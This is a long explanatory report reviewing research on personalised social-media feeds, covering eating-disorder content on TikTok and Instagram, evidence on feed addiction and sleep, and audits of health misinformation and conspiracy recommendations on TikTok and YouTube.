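It is harder to tell whether someone who watches a video wants more like it. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 17 young women in the UK who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Several described a strong urge to look at videos that they knew would make them feel worse, which one called "morbid curiosity". Another said she pressed "not interested" on such videos but also opened the accounts that had posted them, and hated herself for it.

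These women resemble the user in Kleinberg's model, who has an impulsive self and a reflective self, but they lose more than time. The platform receives signals from both selves when the impulsive one opens the account and the reflective one presses the button. One woman said she needed to mute and block more when she was in "a healthy sort of state of mind". Parnell and colleagues suggest that such controls may therefore work least well for the people who are most ill.

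TikTok can fill a feed with videos related to eating disorders without knowing whether the user is ill. For Data School's *TikTok’s recommendation algorithm is harmful to people prone to eating disorders*, researchers in Utrecht and two Dutch news organisations set up 12 automated accounts with an initial interest in dieting, fitness or slim women. Within half an hour, the accounts were getting a constant stream of videos related to eating disorders. They had no illness to detect, so their behaviour was enough to produce that stream. The word "target" is therefore misleading if it implies that TikTok identifies patients, but a patient who lingers on the same videos could get the same stream.

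### Meta's research on Instagram

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked research by Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta). One slide read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), the company's head of research replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported body-image problems. Among those girls, 22% said Instagram made the problems better and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves about a third who said it made them worse.

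The company had asked about 12 issues in all, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues. On every issue except body image, girls with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

This reply corrects a misunderstanding, because one in three girls with body-image problems is a much smaller group than one in three of all girls. But girls who already have these problems are the ones at issue here, and more of them said Instagram made things worse than said it made things better.

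Raychoudhury also stressed that the research "did not measure causal relationships". In notes added to the slides, Facebook said that the results reflected participants' subjective perceptions and that the method was unsuitable for evaluating causal claims. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to the 11 issues on which the results favoured Instagram. The girls were also judging Instagram as a whole, including messages from friends, so their answers don't show what the ranking contributed. Internal researchers had warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page, which a recommender fills, could send users deep into harmful content. Raychoudhury didn't address that warning in the reply.

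#### What unhappy teenagers saw

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes an internal document about Meta's later study. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then compared the answers with samples of what each teenager had seen over three months.

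| What teenagers saw on Instagram | The 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The others |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Posts with mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

"Eating disorder adjacent" is a broad label that covers posts about disordered eating and negative body image, as well as explicit judgements about body types and prominent displays of the chest, buttocks or thighs. Most of this content was within Instagram's rules.

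The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies made up 19% of the sample. If every teenager saw the same number of posts, this group received about 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent ones. An audit that reported only the average share of such posts in teenagers' feeds, 4.7%, would have missed this concentration. But more than half of these posts went to the other teenagers.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish whether such posts made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. The study also sorted teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, not by whether they had been vulnerable beforehand, so the 223 could include both teenagers with older problems and teenagers whose problems began on the app. Gender might also explain part of the gap, if girls both see more fashion and fitness posts and feel worse about their bodies.

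Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The figures don't establish that Instagram does this, because they cover everything the teenagers saw, including any posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, without separating out what the recommender added.

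Meta's existing software, built to catch posts that break the rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers found this unsurprising because Meta had only recently started work on a tool to detect such content. A platform has to detect these posts to limit how often they appear, though a recommender can match them to people who linger on similar ones without any label marking them as harmful. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers.

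### Why recovery videos and harmful ones travel together

Many people with eating disorders look for videos by others who have recovered. *Blurring the Boundaries* analysed 250 top posts collected from ten TikTok recovery hashtags in June 2025. About 58% contained encouragement, education or honest accounts of getting better. But half contained something that reinforced the illness, such as before-and-after pictures, calorie counts or romantic portrayals of starvation, and some posts did both.

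In an average month, the 42 people with eating disorders each received 139 recovery videos as well as the 39 that promoted the illness. People who got more of one kind also got more of the other. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that ranking people by either kind gave the same order, and it was still 0.81 after the researchers allowed for the total number of videos each person received. They had excluded the quarter of videos that carried both kinds of hashtag, so those videos don't explain the correlation.

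If half of the recovery videos in these feeds also contained harmful elements, the average person would have seen about 109 harmful videos in the month instead of 39. This is a rough estimate, because the posts that top a hashtag search may differ from those that reach a feed.

Griffiths and colleagues call the likely mechanism "algorithmic linkage", in which a recommender connects two themes because the same people respond to both. Someone who wants to recover may watch an encouraging video in the morning and a harmful one at night. When many users do this, a system that matches people by past behaviour will treat interest in one kind of video as a sign of interest in the other. Some creators may also add both kinds of hashtag to reach more viewers. If TikTok detects a video's topic more easily than its mood, as the AutoLike tests suggested, it may also be poor at distinguishing videos against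 eating disorders from videos in favour of them.

The young women whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed described the same pattern. One thought she had liked a video about recovery, then got videos about disordered eating and couldn't stop them. Another said her feed had become "either recovery or weight loss". These accounts show how the feed seems to its users. The women were selected from a larger group of 30 interviewees because they had talked about how TikTok affected them.

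The correlation also doesn't establish which kind of video came first. A person who searched for harmful videos might later have received recovery ones. The study recruited its 42 participants partly through eating disorder support organisations, so they may have followed more recovery content than other patients. Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier, more direct test on Pinterest, in which its author viewed recovery posts and the site then recommended posts that reinforced eating disorders.

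Blocking everything about eating disorders would stop feeds from recommending harmful posts about them, but it would also remove posts that people find helpful. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with eating disorders, many of whom used social media for practical advice and for messages about self-compassion. Saukko, who led that research, reports that supportive and harmful posts often appeared within minutes of each other, which made it harder for some participants to stop thinking about weight. Some patient organisations advise people to follow recovery accounts. *Blurring the Boundaries* concludes that this won't work unless people also block harmful accounts and reshape their feeds, which requires self-control that the illness can weaken.

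### What a few minutes of viewing can do

Experiments can show whether these videos make anyone worse, at least over a few minutes, which we can't learn from the feeds alone. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch one of two compilations of TikTok videos lasting seven to eight minutes. One contained pro-anorexia and "fitspiration" videos, which use images of thin or toned bodies to motivate viewers. The other showed nature, cooking, animals and comedy. The women rated their satisfaction with their bodies before and after watching, and how far they accepted society's beauty standards as their own.

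Satisfaction fell most among the women who watched the pro-anorexia videos, and their acceptance of beauty standards rose. Satisfaction also fell in the comparison group, which watched animal and comedy videos, perhaps because all the women had just answered long questionnaires about their eating. The effect of the pro-anorexia videos is therefore the difference between the two falls.

Two-thirds of the 838 women who agreed to take part did not finish. Most of them left before seeing the videos, while answering questionnaires about their bodies or eating. Blackburn and Hogg think these questions may have distressed them, in which case the study lost many of the women who might have reacted most strongly to the videos. The researchers also excluded one woman because she had previously been diagnosed with an eating disorder. The results mainly concern women without a known eating disorder,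 and the effect on people who have one could be larger or smaller.

The compilation was also an unusually concentrated dose, equivalent to some 15 videos at TikTok's average length of about 30 seconds. The average person in *Blurring the Boundaries* would take over eleven days to receive that many videos promoting eating disorders, and would see them scattered among thousands of others. TikTok said the experiment had "significant limitations" and relied on three-year-old data, according to HealthDay's *TikTok Videos Glamorize Eating Disorders and Harm Women's Body Image* (2024). The data do date from 2021, which matters a lot for claims about what TikTok recommends but much less for how people react to a given video.

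Other experiments make a short-term effect more credible. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok, 17 of which reported experiments. Videos of thin ideals, workouts and people's daily meals generally left viewers less satisfied with their bodies or more preoccupied with weight. Videos that encouraged people to accept their bodies, or to think less about looks, tended to have the opposite effect. In one experiment, displaying calorie counts in videos of daily meals made no difference, which suggests that removing them might not be enough.

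The evidence on fitness videos is less settled than a quick reading of the review suggests. The review lists one test of fitspiration videos among those that lowered body satisfaction, but Blackburn and Hogg say the same test found worse mood and more comparison, with no change in body dissatisfaction.

### Does the illness lead to the videos, or the videos to the illness?

In the 2024 study, people whose feeds leaned more towards the four types of video had more severe symptoms. Ill people may seek out such videos (selection), or the videos may make people more ill (influence).

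Selection is plausible because looking for this material can be part of the illness, as people with eating disorders told the British charity Beat. One woman said the "toxic part" of her brain sent her searching for photos of other people when they were underweight. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* also describes a study that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, and both measures increased over time. That fits selection, although the analysis didn't separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students.

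The best evidence that this content influences viewers comes from the experiments, but they found lower body satisfaction for a few minutes, which is far less serious than an eating disorder. Longer studies are few and weak. One followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image. It was too small to detect modest changes within individuals, and it measured how much the girls used TikTok, not what they watched.

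Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, found that people who engaged more with this content also reported being recommended more of it, comparing themselves more with people they saw as better-looking, and having more eating disorder symptoms. These links would fit a spiral in which engagement brings more recommendations, which lead to more comparison and then more symptoms, but a single survey can't show that the steps happened in that order.

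*Blurring the Boundaries*, however, found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the number of videos promoting eating disorders and the severity of symptoms among its 42 ill participants. With so few people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41 but only a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so a strong link is unlikely but a weak one is still possible. If the earlier study's analysis combined ill and healthy people, the link it found may partly reflect the difference between the two groups. The link would then add little to the finding that their feeds differ.

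Selection and influence can both happen, and each would then reinforce the other. The recommender's contribution is any exposure beyond what the person would have found without it, which none of these studies measured.

A field experiment could test whether dieting and appearance videos worsen the symptoms of eating disorders. Researchers could filter these videos out of the feeds of a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers with eating disorders, then track everyone's symptoms for several months. Removing the videos raises fewer ethical problems than adding them. A simpler University of Melbourne project, listed in InsideOut Institute's *A Study of TikTok Use*, recruited people with diagnosed eating disorders until August 2026 and follows them for six months. It could show whether changes in their feeds come before or after changes in their symptoms.

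## Are personalised feeds addictive?

A feed of harmless cooking videos can still hurt someone who watches until three every morning and can't stop. The harm comes from how much they watch and how little control they have. Whether that makes the feed "addictive" depends partly on how addiction is defined.

### Heavy use, habit and addiction

Heavy use means only that someone spends a lot of time on an app. A person who watches TikTok for three hours a day may be content to do so. Psychologists use "habit" for behaviour that a cue triggers without much thought, such as opening Instagram whenever a queue is slow. *Media mastery and digital devices* cites an estimate that 40% of behaviour is habitual, so a habit isn't a problem in itself.

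A person has a self-control problem if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Researchers call use problematic when it interferes with someone's health, work, studies or relationships. Addiction normally involves a cluster of symptoms, which Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

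*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder in either of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both manuals do include addictions to other behaviours, such as gambling disorder in the DSM-5-TR and gaming disorder in the ICD-11.

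There is no agreed diagnosis, so estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the questionnaire. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites an estimate that about 24% of social media users are addicted. In *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction*, 18.3% of 720 students in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh reached the cut-off on a standard scale. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found symptoms of possible addiction in about 2% of American adults on Instagram, according to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*. A paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* puts problematic internet use at over 10% of the world's population, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, but that figure also covers gambling, shopping and gaming.

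Some criteria for addiction are very easy to meet. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 84% of about 1,900 American smartphone owners often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction". One sign was checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did.

### Paying people to use their phones less

An earlier experiment by the same three economists avoided the problem of diagnosis by measuring behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. To economists, a habit means that using an app today increases a person's demand for it tomorrow. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

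The researchers randomised two treatments independently, so some participants got both and some got neither. The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. The limit treatment gave people the option to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override a limit once they had reached it.

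The bonus tests whether use is habit-forming. If past use does not affect present use, people should return to their old level as soon as the payments stop.

| Period | Daily use compared with people who had no bonus |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes less (39%) |
| The next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| The three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

About a third of the reduction survived the end of the payments, and about a fifth was still there in the last period.

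Letting people limit their own app use tests for self-control problems, because someone who already uses an app as much as they want has no reason to restrict their future self. Yet 78% of participants set limits tight enough to stop them from using an app, and kept using the limits into the final weeks. (The 2026 brief reports that 89% used the feature.) Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

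Participants understood habit formation but hardly acted on it. They accurately predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. But those who knew about their bonus three weeks ahead barely cut down before it started, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Their response was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

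#### Where the 31% comes from

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is a person's use in one three-week period, sₜ is the habit stock they bring into it, and ρ (rho) is the fraction that carries over to the next period. A larger stock makes the apps more appealing. At the moment of choosing, temptation increases the appeal of each minute by γ (gamma), an amount the person would not have counted in advance.

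Setting γ to zero removes the self-control problem. Use falls immediately, which shrinks the habit stock and reduces use further. The researchers took the 22-minute reduction from the limit treatment as the direct effect. With habit included, the model predicts a fall of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is roughly what would happen if each minute cut led to a further cut of 0.54 minutes through weaker habit, and so on, since 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) is about 48.

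The 31% fall is a model estimate rather than an observed result, so its accuracy depends on the model. The model assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low. The participants were adult volunteers, studied in the first months of the pandemic. The six apps included web browsers but not TikTok, and the experiment didn't vary how anyone's feed was ranked, so it measured self-control problems with tempting phone apps in general.

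Self-control problems add much more time for some people than for others. By the model's estimate, they add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People can overuse something and still be better off with it. In Kleinberg's model, for example, a user can keep scrolling after they stop enjoying it and still gain from the visit overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform start at $50 billion. The bonus raised overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

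### What does the recommender add?

Suppose someone opens TikTok to fill five minutes. The recommender chooses a clip it predicts will hold their attention, and autoplay starts it, so they don't have to decide to watch. Each swipe brings another clip, and the feed has no end, so they never reach a natural place to stop. Some clips are dull and some are excellent, so the next one might always be worth a look. Psychologists call this pattern variable reward. Laboratory animals that get food at unpredictable intervals keep pressing a lever for longer after the food stops than animals fed predictably.

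Autoplay and endless scrolling are part of the interface and would work even if the videos were random, while personalisation is part of the recommender. Variable reward can come from the interface, the recommender, or other people's reactions to a user's posts. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) found that extra engagement left most users' behaviour unchanged but led some to spend much more time on the platform.

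*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used automated TikTok accounts that searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, then watched only videos on that topic. Of the next 200 videos in each feed, 44.5% were on topic for cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. A user with only one of these interests would therefore get a video they wanted about every two or three swipes, but couldn't predict which swipe would bring it. That looks like variable reward, although a test with automated accounts can't show whether the uncertainty keeps people watching.

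The features can also strengthen each other. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of stopping after each clip, and that personalisation multiplies that chance by 0.8 and autoplay multiplies it by 0.5.

| Feed | Chance of stopping after each clip | Average clips per session |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% | 10 |
| Personalisation only | 8% | 12.5 |
| Autoplay only | 5% | 20 |
| Both | 4% | 25 |

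Personalisation adds 2.5 clips to a session without autoplay and 5 clips to a session with it. The recommender's effect therefore depends on the interface, so there may be no single figure for how much of a person's use it causes.

Researchers have also tested changes to the interface. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) interrupted endless scrolling for 104 people over seven days on four short-video platforms. They compared a simple pop-up with visual or vibrating obstacles that grew stronger over three and a half minutes. The pop-up worked at first, but its effect soon faded as people learned to dismiss it.

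The recommender's effect is harder to isolate in data from ordinary use. More than 1,000 TikTok users shared six months of viewing data with *The Washington Post*, and their average daily watch time roughly doubled over that period, according to YPulse's *Once TikTok’s algorithm learns users’ vibe* (2025). With no comparison group, the data can't show whether the feed got better at holding their attention or they developed a habit that any entertaining app would have produced.

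### What happens without personalisation

The largest test took place on an Indian video app with about 200 million users. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, while 6 million kept the usual ranking. Over a month, the first group's time on the app fell by 35% and the number of posts they viewed fell by 14%, so they seem to have spent about a quarter less time on each post.

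This is strong evidence that personalisation increases use, because the sample was huge and users didn't have to volunteer. But random posts are an unusually poor alternative. A feed of the most popular videos might have kept more people watching, which would make personalisation appear to add less. Users also still spent about two-thirds as much time on the platform without any personalisation. Those who had watched the most hateful content cut back most, but they reported spending more time on other apps, so a fall on one platform can overstate the fall in total use.

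In smaller experiments on TikTok, people reported how they felt about the change. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so reporting their use every day could have caused some of the fall.

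*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union, where the law requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalisation. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid some participants to switch off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, those who had switched off personalisation used Douyin less than a comparison group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had quit went back to using it about as much as the comparison group, and their mental health was worse.

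That result seems to conflict with Allcott's experiment, where people who cut down for three weeks continued to use their phones less. If less use weakens the habit, four weeks of no use should weaken it more. Perhaps people who quit came back to the same attractive feed, while people with the duller feed had learned to like the app less, as they told the researchers. Gao et al. (2025) registered a similar experiment, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, in which participants switch off personalisation by logging out of their accounts. Logging out may also cut people off from the accounts they follow, so a fall in use might not be due only to the change in ranking.

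On X, removing the ranking seems to matter less. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithmic feed off for some users who had it and on for some who didn't. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes the switch to a chronological feed as having a mild and not statistically significant effect on engagement. A chronological feed on X still consists of posts from accounts the user has chosen, whereas a random feed on a video app has almost no connection with the user's tastes.

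#### Addictive or just good?

People would spend less time on a worse feed whether or not the better one was addictive. Holzleitner et al. (2025) report in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* that personalising the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*'s news app increased engagement and made the app easier to navigate, but few people would call its readers addicted.

In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when they choose in advance. The evidence from the 88 TikTok users is mixed, because the less personalised feed gave them more control but less pleasure. Nobody asked them to choose their feed for the next month in advance and pay for that choice, as participants in the limit treatment did.

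Polls offer only indirect evidence on whether heavy users want algorithmic feeds, but many say they prefer them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Heavy users may get more out of algorithmic feeds, or people who like those feeds may become heavy users.

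### The dispute over the word

Anderson and Wood's survey of 1,204 Instagram users is the main evidence that people overestimate their own addiction. 18% of users at least partly agreed that they were addicted, about nine times as many as had symptoms of possible addiction. Anderson and Wood think most excessive use is habitual. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that people who used Instagram more often tended to have stronger habits, but frequency of use did not by itself determine their risk of addiction.

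They partly blame the press. Between November 2021 and November 2024, American news outlets published 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". Thinking of one's use as an addiction may do harm, because it makes self-control harder and increases guilt, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). People who mistake a habit for an addiction also look for the wrong remedy. Someone with a habit can turn off notifications or move the app off the home screen, which would do little for a person with severe cravings.

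However, the 2% figure is uncertain. It represents at most about 24 people in the sample and comes from a questionnaire rather than a clinical interview. It also covers only adults on one platform, so it can't show how common addiction is among teenagers on TikTok.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson goes further than Anderson and Wood. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), he denies any academic consensus that social media is harmful or addictive. He argues that time spent on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school.

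Four new experiments seem to support him. The researchers studied more than 870 young adults and asked some of them to spend no more than 30 or 60 minutes a day on social media. Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that this did not improve their mental health. But the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over their limits. The experiments therefore show that telling people to cut back doesn't help much, and they are weaker evidence about what would happen if people did. People may have gone over because they had poor self-control, or because they didn't want a limit that somebody else had chosen. In the Phone Dashboard experiment, by contrast, people picked their own limits and the software enforced them.

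Those who still see a problem reply that people can lose something valuable without being ill. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that public intervention may be justified when much of people's use exceeds what they would have chosen in advance. An adult who spends an hour on a feed every evening and regrets it has lost that hour, even if they have no diagnosable disorder and their mood scores stay the same.

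Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Anderson and Wood say that habit drives most overuse, and Allcott's team found that habit roughly doubles the effect of poor self-control. Both claims can be true, although one paper warns against the word "addiction" and the other has it in the title. People can also overestimate how ill they are while underestimating how much they will scroll. Participants in Allcott's control group used the six apps about 4% more than they had predicted, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

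The word "addiction" still matters in practice. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, according to Allcott and colleagues. Lawyers for families suing Meta, TikTok and other companies compare social media to cigarettes, as Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* notes. That comparison suggests that all users face the same danger, whereas the evidence points to a minority who lose a lot of time and many who lose little.

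### Attention and sleep

Much of the evidence that links feeds to poor attention and sleep is correlational. In the survey of students in Madhya Pradesh, 22.5% had stayed up all night on social media at least once, and 19.2% used it during lectures. Social media may have kept these students awake and distracted them, but they may also have turned to it because they already couldn't sleep or were bored in lectures.

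The Phone Dashboard experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to treatments that changed their phone use. Both treatments reduced how often participants said they lost sleep to their phones or used them mindlessly, and people who got the bonus said they found it easier to concentrate. But these are self-reports from people who knew they were trying to cut down, and the answers concern phones in general rather than short videos.

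Feeling distracted is also different from losing the ability to pay attention. In a study of Douyin, neither four weeks without personalisation nor four weeks without the app changed participants' cognitive ability. This does not support the idea that a short break improves cognitive ability, though if short videos do lasting damage to attention, a month may be too short to reverse it.

In the clearest experiment on late-night use, a campaign to get people to bed increased their use of the app. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Randomly chosen users who got the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall.

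The platform ran the campaign to reduce late-night viewing, but use remained higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. When these users responded to the sleep reminders, the system recorded the response as interest and recommended similar material. The experiment measured use rather than sleep, so some of the extra viewing may have come from people who would have been awake anyway.

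## Do feeds lead people into health misinformation and conspiracy theories?

Someone who scrolls for just ten minutes a day can still come to believe that a vaccine is dangerous and refuse it. Whether a feed makes such false beliefs more likely depends a lot on the topic. In the best recent comparison, TikTok readily matched its recommendations to an interest in politics, did so for a few days with an interest in the flat-earth theory, and hardly did so with an interest in vaccines or climate change.

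### Where the definitions get difficult

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information, whether or not the person who spreads it means to deceive. By this definition, a true story that misleads isn't misinformation. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of a factual article about a young, healthy person who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Readers may conclude that the vaccine caused the death, or that such deaths are common, even if the article claims neither.

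Suppose a million adults receive a vaccine that never kills anyone, and one in a thousand people their age dies each year from other causes. About 38 of the million will die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. A fact-checker would find no errors in a newspaper that reported each death accurately.

Misleading health advice is harder to define because medical opinion changes. Integrity Institute's *Health Misinformation* includes unsupported opinions as well as inaccurate claims in its definition, and warns that the consensus on parts of COVID-19 shifted rapidly. In early 2020, American health officials advised the general public against wearing masks, then reversed that advice in April. A platform that removed posts recommending masks in March would have removed what soon became official guidance. The institute also says that many platforms exempt personal medical experiences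 from their rules, so anti-vaccine campaigners present their claims as personal stories.

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) looked for videos that broadly fit four criteria: they explain events as secret plots by powerful people, contradict the scientific consensus, rely on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and make claims that nothing could disprove. But some secret plots are real. For 40 years the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis. Before the press exposed this in 1972, an accurate description could have sounded like a conspiracy theory.

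Researchers who audit feeds mostly avoid these hard cases by choosing plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. This makes their counts more reliable but leaves out true stories that mislead.

### Which interests did TikTok follow?

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing kinds of content. The researchers ran 68 automated accounts through American internet connections, most of them in September 2025. The accounts covered US politics, climate change, vaccines and the flat-earth theory, with cooking as a neutral topic.

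In the main test, each of the four disputed topics was assigned eight accounts, four on each side. On the first day, each account searched for phrases such as "why vaccines are dangerous" or "why vaccines are safe and effective", then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that supported its side. After a one-day wait, it spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify the video as suitable or unsuitable for the account. The account watched, liked and bookmarked suitable videos and skipped the rest within a second or two. The account also treated every cooking video as suitable, although it had never searched for one.

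| Topic | Videos on the topic (eight accounts, 15 days) | Average per account per day | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | Rose quickly, then stayed high |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | Rose at first, but cooking overtook it after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | A few at the start, then almost none |
| Climate change | 6 | less than 0.1 | Almost none throughout |

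All the accounts responded to cooking in the same way, so the results compare each topic with the same harmless alternative. Cooking stayed at about a quarter of the feed when the other topic was politics, but it eventually dominated the feed with each of the other three topics.

Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for politics had both been used some 20 to 30 million times. TikTok may be holding back topics that attract misinformation, as it already blocks some searches, often on climate change. But hashtag totals build up over years, and many of the vaccine videos may date from the pandemic, so TikTok could have had fewer new ones to recommend.

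The side an account took also mattered. Accounts that had looked for videos debunking the flat-earth theory received only about eight flat-earth videos of any kind in 15 days. Nearly all of the 735 went to the four accounts posing as believers, about 12 a day each, and most of these videos supported the theory. The pattern was reversed for vaccines. Accounts that had looked for anti-vaccine videos got about two vaccine videos each over the same period, while accounts that had looked for pro-vaccine videos got many more, including more anti-vaccine ones.

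This is reassuring for a parent worried about a teenager who has watched some anti-vaccine videos. An account that liked every such video it met was soon watching cooking videos. A second test is more reassuring, because an interest in cooking was enough to keep the feeds from narrowing around a false claim. Another 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 videos on a disputed topic. Cooking then dominated their feeds whatever the disputed topic, even politics. Watching 25 more videos on that topic three days later barely changed this.

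The accounts were new, however, and cooking is an unusually popular topic. Someone who cares only about vaccines and skips the recipes might get a different feed. Pecher and colleagues also measured each video's topic and which side it took, but not how extreme it was, so their results can't show whether the flat-earth videos became more extreme over time. They use "drift" for any gradual change in a feed, and their results are mainly about narrowing.

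Four further accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics for nine days in January 2026. The share of political videos in their feeds that were on the left or against Donald Trump rose from roughly 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US at the time may explain the imbalance.

### YouTube before and after 2019

YouTube had faced the same accusation years earlier. In January 2019, after criticism from politicians and the press, it said it would recommend less "borderline content" and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, the flat-earth theory and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Markup notes that YouTube didn't remove these videos, so people could still search for them.

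Faddoul and colleagues began recording recommendations three months before the announcement. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching after the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They then used software trained on known conspiracy videos to estimate how many of the most-recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories.

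The share of conspiracy recommendations reached almost 10% at the end of 2018. It fell from April 2019 to a low of about 3% in early June, then partly recovered. YouTube announced that viewing of such content from recommendations had fallen 50% by June and 70% by December. Faddoul and colleagues found these claims mostly consistent with their data, but less so when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos. By that measure, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the change.

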